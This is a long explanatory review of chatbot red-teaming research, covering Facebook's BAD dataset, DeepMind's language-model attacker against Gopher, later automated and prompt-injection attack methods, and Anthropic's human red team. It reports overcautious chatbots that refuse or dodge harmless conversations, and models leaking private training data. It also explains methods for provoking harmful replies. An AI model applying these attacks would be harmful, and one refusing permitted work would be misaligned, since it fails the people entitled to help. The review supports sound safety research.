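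The method worked less well on the full-sized BlenderBot under attack. With baked-in safety, 75.6% of its replies on the adversarial test were safe, compared with 87.2% when the same classifier screened replies directly. With a different classifier, the figures were 78.3% and 83.9%. The comparisons are fair because each of the four systems supplied 30 of the test conversations. Imitating the classifier's decisions evidently preserved only part of its protection. The researchers didn't report a baked-in model that used the BAD-trained classifier, so their results don't show how well the two new methods would have worked together.

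Baked-in safety gave the best results on the Wikipedia comments, scoring between 99.4% and 100%. However, the version trained from scratch also changed the subject in 97.2% of its replies to Reddit threads. The researchers' own filter had flagged offensive content in only about 30% of the Reddit training examples, so this chatbot was avoiding many harmless conversations. It may have scored 100% on the Wikipedia comments by treating almost any text from the internet as dangerous.

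Facebook used a modified version of the idea in its next chatbot. According to *BlenderBot 2.0*, a page from ParlAI, the company's platform for dialogue research, the new model learned to add a warning marker to the end of its unsafe replies. A separate program could then detect the marker and substitute a safer reply. This approach needs only one model, but it gives up part of the original aim, because a user could ignore the marker as easily as remove a classifier.

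Researchers have since also put safe replies into pretraining, the earliest and largest stage of training. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes turning harmful web pages into dialogues in which an assistant politely refuses a request and explains why. Models trained this way can still be too cautious. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports that SafeLM, a model whose safety training began in pretraining, refused to describe a trip to Japan in a Shakespearean style.

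### Safety and engagingness

A chatbot could stay safe by changing the subject after every message, but it would be useless. To check for this, Xu and colleagues showed judges pairs of conversations, one with BlenderBot alone and one with BlenderBot plus the BAD-trained classifier, and asked which speaker they would rather talk to for a long conversation. The judges chose the version with the classifier in 47% of comparisons, which was not a statistically significant difference from 50%.

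That result doesn't rule out a modest loss from the classifier, because the same test found a 40–60 split significant but not a 45–55 split. More reassuringly, the BAD-trained system changed the subject in 0.3% of its replies in ordinary conversation, compared with 4.9% for the system with the 2019 classifier. Its better safety score therefore didn't come from simply flagging more messages.

But these were friendly conversations in which people rarely raised anything difficult. Neither measure would reveal a chatbot that abandoned a serious discussion of racism or illness as soon as the classifier flagged a word. The baked-in model that avoided nearly all Reddit threads easily passed both, with a 45% preference score and no subject changes.

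The way a system declined also affected how much people liked it. Judges significantly preferred the bare BlenderBot to a baked-in version that responded to offensive content with a bland apology, 60% to 40%. When the chatbot proposed a new topic instead, the gap narrowed to 54% versus 46% and was no longer significant.

Making the model avoid whole subjects had a clearer trade-off. The researchers trained another classifier to recognise politics, religion, drugs, medical advice, and sex and relationships. Alone, it raised BlenderBot's score on the adversarial test only to 73.3%, and judges preferred the model without it by 63% to 37%. Combined with the BAD-trained classifier, it gave the project's highest safety score, 96.6%, with no measurable loss of appeal. But the combined system changed the subject in 4.8% of ordinary replies, 16 times as often as the BAD-trained classifier alone. Xu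 and colleagues preferred the safety classifier for practical use, and the 2021 paper omits the topic classifier.

### BAD in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use BAD as training data. *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a shared task on detecting unsafe chatbot replies. Entrants received BAD in the original English and in machine translations into seven languages, along with the 2019 conversational data and a larger collection called ProsocialDialog.

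The tests came from newer datasets, and the organisers defined unsafe replies using a list of hazards that included violent crime, weapons and self-harm. The best team appears to have trained its model on the supplied data. On the multilingual test, its classifier would rank an unsafe reply as more dangerous than a safe one about 96% of the time. On questions about the norms and laws of particular countries, the figure was 48%, no better than guessing.

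The older data were evidently still useful, though the results don't show how much BAD contributed relative to the other two sets. Xu and colleagues had acknowledged as a limitation that all their annotators were English speakers in the United States, which is consistent with the failure on cultural questions. They had also warned that deciding by consensus could overlook offence to minorities.

BAD is one of the older open safety datasets. Of the 144 that Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024) reviewed in *SafetyPrompts*, only 25 had appeared by the end of 2021, compared with 59 in 2024 alone. They list BAD among the broad red-teaming datasets. Thirteen of the newer datasets contain prompts designed to defeat models that already have safety training, often by elaborate means, whereas the workers who produced BAD were told to talk naturally.

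BAD's standard for a good reply is also dated. Its labels record whether a reply is offensive, so a random change of subject counts as a complete success. *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites BAD as evidence that safe conversation depends on context, but tests whether an assistant keeps helping. Its simulated users made a harmless request and became steadily more abusive over five turns. By the last turn, Gemini 3.1 Pro had ended the conversation outright in 24 of 48 cases. Claude Fable 5 offered to continue in all 48 but did any work on the request in only 7, while Grok 4.5 kept working in 44.

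## DeepMind's red teaming by language model, February 2022

Facebook's attackers were all people, so every new conversation cost money. On 7 February 2022, DeepMind published a method that used a language model as the attacker. Perez and colleagues had one model write questions, a chatbot answer them and a classifier pick out the offensive answers. They argued that relying on paid people limits the number and variety of failures a developer can find. Automating the writing let them put half a million questions to a single chatbot.

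### Earlier automatic attacks on chatbots

Researchers had already used programs to attack chatbots. *Say What I Want* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) describes an attempt by Tianxing He and James Glass to find messages that would make a chatbot give replies from a list of offensive ones. Their search needed access to the chatbot's internal parameters and, according to Liu and colleagues, failed to produce the exact replies on the list.

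Their own attack needed no such access. They trained a second model to take a desired reply and write a message that would elicit it from the chatbot. They first trained it on 160,000 of the chatbot's replies, each paired with the message that had produced it. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model according to how similar the chatbot's answer was to the desired reply.

Three of the four researchers then worked on a version that could also try to make the chatbot say a particular word. In *Chat as Expected*, Liu, Derr and colleagues (2020) trained a new small attacker for each target and stopped as soon as it succeeded. For single words, the attacker wrote messages of up to five tokens, and its reward rose as the target word became more probable in the chatbot's reply. It succeeded for 65% of 200 common words and 30% of 50 offensive ones, even with twice as many rounds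 for the offensive ones. The reward for single words used the chatbot's word probabilities, which an ordinary user cannot see, although Liu and colleagues call this a black-box attack, meaning that the attacker has access only to the chatbot's inputs and outputs.

Xu and colleagues at Facebook cited the 2020 attack in their paper on BAD as an example of using reinforcement learning to find prompts that lead an unprotected chatbot to give undesirable replies. Perez and colleagues at DeepMind cited both the 2019 and the 2020 attacks. They objected that earlier automatic attacks tended to produce arbitrary or unintelligible text, and that nobody had examined whether such attacks could explain where and why a model fails. The first objection is a little unfair to the 2020 attack, which started from a language model trained on Twitter posts so that its messages would read naturally. The second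 is stronger, because an attacker that stops after making a chatbot produce one chosen word reveals little about the chatbot's other failures.

DeepMind's attacker was a large general-purpose language model that could already write fluent questions on almost any subject. It had no target word or reply, and any answer that the classifier judged offensive counted as a success.

### Questions, answers and a judge

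In this method, a red LM writes a test question, the target LM answers it, and a classifier uses both the question and the answer to estimate the probability, r, that the answer is offensive. An r of 0.5 or more counts as a failure.

The target was the prompted Gopher chatbot, whose prompt described a respectful, polite and inclusive assistant. The red LM was the same 280-billion-parameter Gopher model with a different prompt. For the classifier, Perez and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.4-billion-parameter version of Gopher on BAD.

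The attacker needed only the chatbot's answer and the classifier's score. Developers could therefore use the same procedure on a chatbot whose parameters they could not inspect, or replace the classifier with a simple program that looks for phone numbers.

### Four ways to write the questions

The simplest method was zero-shot generation, in which the red LM gets an instruction but no examples. The prompt was the start of a numbered list of questions to ask someone, and Gopher continued it. The researchers repeated this until they had 500,000 different questions, cutting each output after the first question mark. The prompt didn't specify provocative questions, so most were small talk about work, family or hobbies.

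Stochastic few-shot generation added five of those questions to the list as examples, favouring ones that had already drawn offensive answers. It picked them at random, weighting each question by exp(r/T), where r was the offensiveness score of its answer and T, the temperature, was 0.1. It was therefore e^8, or about 2,981, times as likely to pick a question with a score of 0.9 as one with a score of 0.1.

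The weights had to be this steep because more than 96% of the exchanges in the pool were harmless. If every failure had scored 0.9 and every other question 0.1, these weights would have made about 99% of the examples failures. With T = 1, a question scoring 0.9 would have been only 2.2 times as likely to appear as one scoring 0.1.

For supervised learning, the researchers trained the red LM on 90% of the zero-shot questions that had drawn offensive answers, and kept the rest to check its progress. They went through the data only once so that the model would not memorise the questions.

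Reinforcement learning started from that supervised model. The red LM wrote a question, the chatbot answered, and the red LM received a reward of −log(1 − r), or −3 if it had not written a question mark. With natural logarithms, the reward is about 0.1 when r is 0.1, 0.7 when r is 0.5, 2.3 when r is 0.9 and 4.6 when r is 0.99. The reward therefore keeps growing as the classifier becomes more certain, even when r is already close to 1. The red LM also learned to predict its reward, and training made questions more probable if they earned more than predicted and less probable if they earned less.

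The researchers penalized the model for drifting from the starting model, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities. In its usual form, it is the sum of p × log(p/q) over every possible next token, where p is the token's probability in the trained model and q is its probability in the starting model. It is zero when the models agree. If the trained model gives a 50% chance to a token that the starting model gave 1%, and scales down all the others by the same factor, the penalty at that step is about 1.6.

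The training loss was α times this penalty plus (1 − α) times the ordinary reinforcement learning loss. Perez and colleagues tried α = 0.4, 0.35 and 0.3. Lower values allowed the red LM to drift further from its starting point to increase its reward.

### Results on the Gopher chatbot

The chatbot gave offensive answers to 18,444 of the 500,000 zero-shot questions, a rate of 3.7%. The other methods had higher rates. For comparison, the researchers also asked the chatbot questions from BAD.

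| Source of questions | Offensive answers | Offensive questions | Self-BLEU | Distinct three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 2.3% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
| Few-shot, T = 0.1 | 7.7% | 7.1% | 44.3 | 66.8% |
| Supervised | 8.7% | 9.0% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 13.5% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 19.5% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
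| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 18.9% | 84.4 | 23.3% |
| People (BAD) | 11.7% | 35.6% | 48.5 | 69.1% |

Self-BLEU measures repetition in a set of questions. A program compares each question with 1,000 others from the same source and scores how much its wording overlaps with the most similar one, so a high score means the questions resemble one another.

Few-shot generation doubled the zero-shot rate with almost no loss of variety and required no training. Reinforcement learning with α = 0.3 reached 42.3%, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". They mostly asked what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it.

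A much smaller red LM, a 7-billion-parameter version of Gopher, also worked well. Its zero-shot questions drew offensive answers 4.3% of the time, and few-shot generation with T = 0.001 raised this to 13.4%. That almost equals the 13.9% from reinforcement learning with α = 0.4 on a model 40 times the size, and the questions were more varied, with a Self-BLEU of 33.7, but 36% of them were offensive themselves. For a developer who wanted broad coverage, prompting looks like the better choice because it takes less compute, and reinforcement learning was worthwhile mainly for drawing offensive answers at higher rates than prompting ever did.

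Perez and colleagues sorted the failing zero-shot questions into 100 groups by wording and found that the chatbot tended to go along with questions that assumed it would do something unethical. It also often answered questions about embarrassing moments vulgarly. The researchers then looked for phrases common in offensive answers and traced one to a joke about dyslexic people that occurred 546 times in Gopher's training data.

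In a summary published with the paper, Perez and colleagues suggest using these findings to fix the chatbot by blocking risky phrases, removing the offending training data, adding examples of good behaviour to the prompt, and training the model to make its bad answers less likely. Facebook had retrained its classifier and attacked it again in 2019, but Perez and colleagues didn't do this with the chatbot, so the paper doesn't show how much safer these fixes could have made it. Later in 2022, DeepMind used automatically written questions in training Sparrow.

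### Why the questions became repetitive

Reinforcement learning rewards a red LM for the average success of its questions. If a question about invisibility happens to get a high reward, training makes similar questions more probable. The model then writes more of them and gets more high rewards, which make them more probable still. A different kind of question that works equally well gets no extra reward for being new, and the model becomes less and less likely to write one.

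The KL penalty slows this down. In theory, if training found the best possible trade-off, the red LM would write each question with probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(R(1 − α)/α), where R is the question's average reward. If one question's answers always scored 0.99 and another's always scored 0.1, the probability of the first relative to the second would grow by a factor of about 850 with α = 0.4, but about 36,000 with α = 0.3. Real training only approximates this, but the calculation helps explain why such a small change in α raised Self-BLEU from 51.8 to 84.4.

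At that ideal point, two equally successful questions would keep their original frequencies relative to each other. In practice, the questions probably narrowed further, because the red LM learned from only 16 at a time and could settle on the first successful pattern before trying many others.

A high failure rate can therefore come from very few weaknesses. Among 2,598 questions, a 42.3% failure rate means about 1,100 offensive answers, but a developer who fixed the chatbot's answers about invisibility might eliminate most of them. The same number of zero-shot questions would draw only about 96 offensive answers, but those would be much more likely to expose different problems. Perez and colleagues treat the methods as complementary, using the varied ones for coverage and the repetitive ones to imitate an attacker who has found something that works.

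### Private data, group bias and longer conversations

Perez and colleagues used the same procedure to look for other kinds of harm, changing the prompt or the judge. To find leaked training data, they checked the answers to the 500,000 zero-shot questions for any run of 13 words that also occurred in Gopher's training data, and found 1,709 such answers. In 821 cases the passage occurred only once in the training data, so the model could reproduce even text it had rarely seen. Outsiders could not easily repeat this test because they don't have the training data.

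The red LM generated 100,000 questions for each of four kinds of contact details. The chatbot gave phone numbers in 3,206 answers, including 479 different numbers from its training data. Around 200 of those belonged to helplines, and the chatbot sometimes gave one out in the wrong context or presented it as its own number. It gave email addresses in 11,683 answers, including 749 different addresses from the training data, some of which belonged to real people. Of the 825 different US social security numbers it produced, 32 were in the training data and 31 of those looked fake.

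Only one answer contained a home address, apparently invented, and Perez and colleagues conclude that the risk of the model giving a valid one is low. This conclusion applies only to questions of this kind and to addresses in the format their program recognised.

The test for bias compared how often the chatbot gave offensive answers about different groups of people. The red LM wrote names of groups and question templates with a blank for the name, using 20 offensive questions from BAD as examples for the templates. The researchers asked the chatbot the same questions about each group. Its answers about white men and some other majority groups were offensive more often than its answers about Jains or Sufi Muslims. Perez and colleagues think this happened because the chatbot's prompt led it to favour minority groups whose values matched the prompt, but they don't report changing the prompt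 to check. The classifier could also have contributed if a group's name alone affected the score.

To test whole conversations, the red LM and the chatbot took turns, sending up to eight messages each. One prompt described a user trying to provoke the chatbot subtly, and another version added two of the 85 BAD conversations with the most offensive chatbot replies. Across 4,000 conversations per method, every adversarial method tended to draw more offensive replies as the conversation went on.

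The chatbot was also more likely to give an offensive reply if all its earlier replies had been offensive. Perez and colleagues conclude that developers should end offensive conversations as early as possible. That may be good advice, but the pattern doesn't prove that one offensive reply causes the next. Conversations with a long run of offensive replies also have the most provocative users or subjects, which would produce the same pattern.

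### Comparison with human attackers

The paper concludes that reinforcement learning with α = 0.4 produced questions about as difficult and varied as those of paid human attackers. The results in the table are close, with offensive answers at 13.9% for reinforcement learning and 11.7% for the human attackers, and Self-BLEU at 51.8 and 48.5 respectively.

The red LM also relied less on open abuse. People's inoffensive questions drew offensive answers about 5% of the time, while the red LM's did so about 10% of the time. For offensive questions, the rates were about 24% and 39%. (The paper's text gives the breakdown for the red LM under α = 0.3, but the figures only match the totals for α = 0.4.)

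However, the comparison put the human attackers at a disadvantage. BAD's workers had seven messages to provoke a chatbot and usually succeeded more often as the conversation went on, but DeepMind used only their opening questions. An opening such as a greeting may have been the first step of a later attack. The workers had also been attacking Facebook's chatbots and had never seen Gopher, whereas every DeepMind method except zero-shot generation used feedback from the chatbot being tested.

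The classifier is a larger problem, because the red LM learned from the same classifier that later measured its success. If the classifier wrongly flagged some harmless kind of answer, reinforcement learning would have steered the red LM towards questions that produced such answers, and each false positive would have counted as a success. The people who wrote the BAD questions had no opportunity to exploit this classifier's mistakes. Xu and colleagues had similarly warned in 2020 that a chatbot will appear perfect if the same classifier screens its replies and then grades them.

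Training the classifier on BAD could distort the results in other ways. Its training data probably included many of the human questions, followed by other chatbots' labelled replies, and this could have raised or lowered its scores for Gopher's answers. The classifier may also have been less accurate on the red LM's questions, because they differed from anything in BAD.

Perez and colleagues found and corrected one distortion of this sort. Because BAD's workers always wrote first and were offensive far more often than the chatbots, the classifier had learned to rate messages in odd-numbered positions as more likely to be offensive. It flagged the red LM's questions 3.5 times as often as the chatbot's answers. When the researchers added the message "Hello" before each question, which moved the question to an even-numbered position, the flagged share fell by a factor of 3.5. The offensive-question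 figures in the table include this correction. The correction addressed a pattern in the order of messages, but the classifier may also have learned subtler patterns in their wording.

The classifier was also no more accurate than Facebook's, although the paper gives its much higher F1 as the reason for using it. The reported F1 scores on BAD are 87.5 for DeepMind's classifier and 80.8 for Facebook's. But DeepMind's classifier labelled 84.5% of messages correctly, so it made about 403 errors on BAD's test set of 2,598 messages. Only 944 of those messages are offensive, and with 403 errors the highest possible F1 on the offensive class is about 82, so the 87.5 cannot be the F1 for that class.

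A score of 87.5 is possible only for the safe class, which is larger and easier to classify. The reported figures imply that DeepMind's classifier would score about 80 on the offensive class, slightly below Facebook's 80.8. Facebook's classifier was also slightly more accurate, at 85.1%.

The classifier identified the 18,444 failures. Because real failures are rare, even a low rate of false alarms matters, and if the classifier wrongly flagged just 1% of harmless answers, nearly 5,000 of the reported failures would be mistakes. Perez and colleagues acknowledge that a flawed classifier may raise false alarms, and suggest using other classifiers or people to check what it flags. The comparison between human and machine-written questions would have been much more convincing if they had applied that check to equal samples of answers to each.

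They also argue that the red LM found failures that people had missed. Of the 100 phrases in the red LM's questions that most often led to offensive answers, 35 never occurred in anything that BAD's human attackers wrote. They also listed the 100 phrases in the chatbot's answers that were most likely to lead to an offensive verdict, and 37 of these did not occur anywhere in BAD. This second comparison is weak evidence of what the attackers missed, because BAD contains replies from different chatbots with their own vocabularies.

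### The count of BAD questions

According to Perez and colleagues, BAD contains 2,598 conversation-starting questions, and they used the same number from each of their own methods. Xu and colleagues report that BAD's test set also has 2,598 messages, and the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, lists the same number of test examples.

The test set has only 191 conversations, so it cannot supply 2,598 openings. The questions could have come from the whole dataset, since it is quite plausible that 2,598 of its 5,784 conversations begin with a question. The match with the test set would then be a coincidence.

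DeepMind's classifier marked 35.6% of the human questions as offensive, and 36.3% of the messages in Facebook's test set are labeled offensive. This is another near-match, which makes a coincidence less likely. If DeepMind used the entire test set by mistake, about half of its "human" questions were chatbot replies, and the comparison with people is invalid.

But the paper's appendix prints a random sample of the BAD questions, and every one contains a question and reads like the start of a conversation. A random sample of the test set would almost certainly have included some plain statements. The researchers may have used genuine opening questions and taken the number from the wrong place, but the published details aren't enough to confirm this.

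### Later work on diversity

Later researchers also used automatic attackers but tried to make the attacks more varied. In December 2022, *Constructing Highly Inductive Contexts for Dialogue Safety through Controllable Reverse Generation* used machine-written text to expand BAD. The resulting dataset, BAD+, has more than 120,000 contexts in 12 categories, and it exposed safety problems in three chatbots, including Facebook's BlenderBot.

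Casper and colleagues (2023) objected in *Explore, Establish, Exploit* that automatic methods usually depend on an existing classifier, which limits developers to finding harms that somebody has already defined precisely. Much of the work of red teaming, however, is discovering what a model might do wrong. The objection applies to DeepMind's search for offensive language, which started with Facebook's labels.

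Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) studied this repetition in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*. They found that a stronger KL penalty preserved variety but made attacks much less effective, because it kept the attacker close to a starting model that might be bad at attacking. They added two kinds of reward instead. An entropy bonus encourages the attacker to spread its probability over many outputs. A novelty reward compares each new attack with all the earlier ones in both wording and meaning. Under the formula for meaning, an attack loses a little reward for every earlier attack it resembles, so the attacker earns less each time it repeats a question.

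In the first experiment, the attacker added a few words to the beginning of a film review and tried to make GPT-2, a small language model, continue it with toxic text. The curious attacker succeeded about as often as one trained in the ordinary way, and its attacks were more varied. Against models trained to follow instructions, its attacks succeeded more often and were more varied. Hong and colleagues also compared it with an attacker rewarded for drawing out varied replies. Rewarding varied replies helped less, since an attacker can get them from the same few kinds of question.

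In December 2024, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI split the task into two steps in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*. They first had a language model list many different goals, such as getting instructions for a particular crime, and then trained an attacker to achieve whichever goal it was given. For each goal, the language model also wrote a yes-or-no question for judging the reply, an approach that Beutel and colleagues trace partly to Sparrow. An attacker could no longer earn full reward by repeating one successful request, because the reply had to meet the current goal.

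The attacker could still use the same trick for every goal. The researchers therefore let it try several times in a row, showed it its previous attempts, and rewarded it for succeeding with a different style or tactic. They report that the resulting attacks were highly effective and much more varied than those from earlier general methods.

The separate judging questions also extended automated red teaming to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a tool's output. The attacker might instruct the model to do almost anything, so no single classifier for offensive language could determine whether the attack had worked.

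Automatic attackers have not replaced human ones, and the *IH-Challenge* researchers still relied on people to attack their retrained model in 2026.

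## Anthropic's human red team and its released dataset, 2021 to 2022

DeepMind automated the writing of attacks but still needed a classifier trained on Facebook's data to judge the chatbot's replies. Anthropic went back to human attackers and had them judge the replies as well. It trained a preference model on their judgments and used that model to make its chatbots safer. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, August 2022) described the attacks and released 38,961 of them. Two earlier Anthropic papers had supplied the chatbot and the training method.

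### The prompted assistant

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, wanted an assistant that was helpful, honest and harmless. Their simplest method was to put a 4,600-word prompt before each conversation. It contained 14 invented conversations in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate, and the model continued in the same manner. Two of the researchers wrote the prompt without much planning. The assistant in the examples never refused a dangerous request or resisted manipulation.

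To test the prompt, Anthropic researchers had models with up to 52 billion parameters continue 1,000 short passages, half of them toxic, and scored the results with an automatic toxicity detector. Without the prompt, larger models wrote more toxic text. The prompt reduced toxicity, and for the toxic passages the reduction grew with model size. A prompt of a few pages therefore looked like an easy safety measure that might work better as models grew.

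But the passages were fixed in advance, and nobody was adapting them to get past the prompt. Askell and colleagues had already built a chat interface that showed people two replies and let them choose one, and they noted that a very similar interface would work for red teaming.

### Training on the more harmful reply

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) gave crowdworkers two tasks with a chatbot that offered two replies at each turn. In one, crowdworkers asked for help and picked the better reply. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful replies, such as help with planning a robbery, and picked the more harmful one. The conversation continued from the reply they picked, so red-team conversations tended to become more harmful.

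Each choice became one training example containing the conversation so far, the two replies and a record of which one the worker judged more harmful. Training minimised log(1 + e^(b − g)), where g is the preference model's score for the less harmful reply and b is its score for the more harmful one. This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the worker's judgment. It is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.13 when the less harmful reply scores 2 higher, and 2.13 when it scores 2 lower. Training therefore mostly changes the scores of pairs that the model ranks incorrectly, and has little effect on pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin.

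A conversation with four exchanges could supply four such examples. Bai and colleagues dropped every choice in which the worker expressed only the weakest preference. That left about 42,000 red-team comparisons from attacks on a chatbot based on the 2021 prompt, and 2,000 from attacks on one that used rejection sampling. They also had 96,000 helpfulness comparisons from the same two kinds of chatbot.

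Bai and colleagues did not define "harmful" for the workers. They hoped that varied judgments from many people would be as useful as a smaller set with carefully checked labels. But the judgments were noisy. When Anthropic's researchers made the same choices on about 320 examples from the combined data, they agreed with the workers about 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

On BAD, an outside dataset, the preference model gave significantly lower scores to chatbot replies that Facebook's workers had labelled unsafe, even though it had been trained on conversations with different chatbots. Bai and colleagues looked only at the first reply in each conversation and compared the distributions of scores, so the result doesn't show how many unsafe replies the model would have caught.

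### Evasive answers

Bai and colleagues then used the preference model's scores as the reward in RLHF. A chatbot trained this way on only helpfulness comparisons was far easier to red team than one trained on both helpfulness and red-team comparisons, so any safety came from the red-team data, not from RLHF itself.

Many early versions trained on both had a different fault, giving the same exaggerated answer to anything remotely sensitive. For example, they advised users to seek therapy whenever they expressed displeasure. Refusing is an easy way to score well on harmlessness, because the chatbot only has to recognise a harmful request.

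Bai and colleagues also blamed their own instructions, which told workers to always pick the worse reply so that attackers could fully exploit the chatbot's weaknesses. This suited the search for failures better than it suited training, because the conversations rarely included a good answer to a persistent attacker. The chatbot learned what to avoid but not what to do instead. The researchers had wanted it to act something like a hostage negotiator, explaining why a request was harmful and perhaps talking the person out of it.

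Anthropic partly solved the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in RLHF, and advised others to have workers choose the better reply. However, in early trials, workers who had to provoke harmful replies and also pick the least harmful one sometimes got confused and made mistakes.

### Four kinds of chatbot

Ganguli and colleagues used the red-teaming interface to compare ways of protecting a chatbot. As in BAD, workers saw a short list of example topics but were otherwise free to choose their approach. Their instructions were to be creative, avoid obvious profanity and stay on one topic. Before each attack, they briefly described their plan in writing.

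After each message, the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. These choices supplied the comparisons for training, and seeing two replies gave the attacker two chances at every step. If a chatbot gives a harmful reply 10% of the time, at least one of two independent replies will be harmful 19% of the time. The researchers asked for four exchanges, and most conversations had between one and four. At the end, the worker rated how successfully they had made the assistant say something bad, from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). Five conversations made up one paid task.

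The workers attacked four types of chatbot without knowing which one they were talking to. The plain chatbot had only one example conversation in its prompt, to establish the format. The prompted chatbot either had the 14 conversations from 2021 in its prompt or had been trained to behave as if it did. The third type used rejection sampling, and the fourth was the prompted chatbot after RLHF. Each type came in three sizes, and in the last two types the preference model was the same size as the chatbot. The table shows how many attacks each received.

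| Parameters | Plain | Prompted | Rejection sampling | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 1,151 | 2,044 | 1,445 | 2,498 |
| 13 billion | 2,587 | 2,174 | 1,263 | 2,292 |
| 52 billion | 1,414 | 17,739 | 1,273 | 3,081 |

The largest prompted chatbot received 46% of all attacks because those conversations supplied the training data for the preference models. Most of the 42,000 comparisons that Bai and colleagues used probably also came from those conversations.

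### Which chatbots resisted attack

Ganguli and colleagues measured an attack's success in two ways. The attacker rated it, and the researchers took the preference model's lowest score for any reply in the conversation, where a lower score meant the reply was rated more harmful.

Rejection sampling resisted attacks best on both measures. The chatbot wrote 16 drafts, and the worker saw the two that the preference model scored as least harmful. Suppose an attack makes 80% of drafts harmful, the drafts vary independently, and the preference model ranks them perfectly. The worker then sees a harmful reply only if at least 15 drafts are harmful, which happens about 14% of the time. Without the preference model, at least one of two replies would be harmful 96% of the time.

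Ganguli and colleagues read the conversations and believe this chatbot was often harmless because it was evasive. This is consistent with the trouble Bai and colleagues had with the same training data. The attackers rated only harm, so their ratings don't measure how often the chatbot dodged questions it could have answered safely.

Attackers did about as well against the prompted chatbot as against the plain one, and at 52 billion parameters the preference model scored the prompted one as more harmful. This surprised Ganguli and colleagues, given the 2021 results, and they suggest that the fixed passages used then were less adversarial than a live attacker. The measures also differed. A toxicity detector picks up abusive language, whereas a worker could count polite advice on committing a crime as a success. A prompt full of helpful answers with no refusals might reduce abusive language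 without reducing that kind of advice.

Ganguli and colleagues' main finding was that RLHF chatbots became harder to attack as they grew, while the other types showed no trend with size. The RLHF trend appeared only in the preference model's scores, and the attackers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size for any type of chatbot.

This is a serious weakness, because RLHF had trained these chatbots to score well under the same preference model that graded them. Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote to the paper that good scores are expected by design. The larger chatbots may have become safer, or they may only have become better at scoring well under the preference model. DeepMind's comparison had a similar flaw, because DeepMind trained its red LM with the classifier it later used to measure the red LM's success.

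The attackers' ratings are not decisive either. They are coarse and subjective, and a worker facing a well-behaved chatbot may give a minor lapse a high rating, which would hide a real improvement. The trend may well be real, but it needed confirmation from people who had not chosen the attacks. Anthropic nevertheless states it as fact in an undated policy note. The evidence for rejection sampling is stronger because people and the preference model agreed about it.

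Different workers attacked different chatbots, so the researchers also fitted a statistical model that accounted for each worker's average skill, how harmful the plan was and which website the worker came from. The main results held after this adjustment. However, the model treats each worker's skill as constant. The protected chatbots were trained on data from attacks on the prompted one, so attacks on them began later. If workers improved in the meantime, the protected chatbots faced more skilled attackers, and the comparison understates how much the protection helped.

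Neither method made a chatbot completely safe. Even with RLHF or rejection sampling, some replies had very low harmlessness scores.

### The attackers and their welfare

The red team had 324 members, all in the United States. Anthropic recruited 307 through Mechanical Turk and 17 through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. About 50 members produced roughly 80% of the attacks, or around 620 each, while the rest averaged fewer than 30. Some workers were consistently better than others at drawing out harmful replies. Of the 115 who answered a demographic survey, 94 were white and none was under 25.

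A small group of experienced attackers can be useful, as Xu and colleagues had argued about BAD, but it also means that the dataset largely reflects the ideas of about 50 people. Paying Mechanical Turk workers between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations reduced the variety further, because they earned more by working faster, and some repeatedly reused one sentence with a couple of words changed. The dataset therefore contains fewer distinct attacks than its size suggests.

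Anthropic interviewed people who protect content moderators at technology companies. These interviewees recommended paying workers for their time instead of for meeting quotas, because quotas add stress. Anthropic followed this advice for the workers who later reviewed the conversations, but not for the great majority of the attackers. It paid the reviewers at least $20 an hour.

Anthropic took other precautions for both attackers and reviewers. The instructions warned about disturbing content and suggested breaks, walks and time limits. Attackers chose their own topics, so they could avoid any they found distressing. Reviewers could not choose what they read, but they could preview a conversation and skip it. Anthropic restricted reviewing to Upwork freelancers, with whom it had closer contact, and gave them a chat channel where they could talk to one another and to the researchers.

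In a survey, reviewers rated from 0 to 4 how strongly the work had made them feel each of ten emotions. The average was 0.31 for "upset" and 1.73 for "attentive". Ganguli and colleagues conclude that people generally enjoyed the work. The result is encouraging, but the evidence is thin. It comes from 49 responses by 15 people, and anyone who found the task upsetting could have stopped before answering. The ratings also cover only the reviewers. For the attackers, the paper reports only that surveys and informal feedback were positive.

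### Disagreement about success

To see whether others agreed with the attackers, Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate each of 1,000 conversations on the same 0-to-4 scale. Half of the conversations were attacks on the largest prompted chatbot and half were on the largest RLHF one.

The researchers measured agreement among the attacker and the three reviewers with Fleiss's kappa, which is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible beyond chance. Kappa was 0.32, and it rose to 0.49 when they counted ratings of 3 or 4 as success and everything else as failure.

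Across the whole dataset, attackers reported success about 35% of the time. If all the raters here reported success at the same rate, two of them would agree by chance on whether an attack had worked in 54.5% of cases, and a kappa of 0.49 would mean that they actually agreed in about 77%. Leaving out the attackers' own ratings raised kappa to 0.55, so the reviewers agreed with one another a little more than they agreed with the attackers.

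This is similar to the level of agreement in BAD, but Facebook had three other people check every message. The attacker's rating is the only human rating for the roughly 38,000 attacks that Anthropic's reviewers did not read.

Some disagreement was probably unavoidable, because many attackers asked for dangerous information rather than insults, and Ganguli and colleagues were not sure their workers knew enough to judge the answers. Someone who knows no chemistry cannot tell whether instructions for making a drug would work, and may rate confident but useless instructions as a complete success.

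### Kinds of harm

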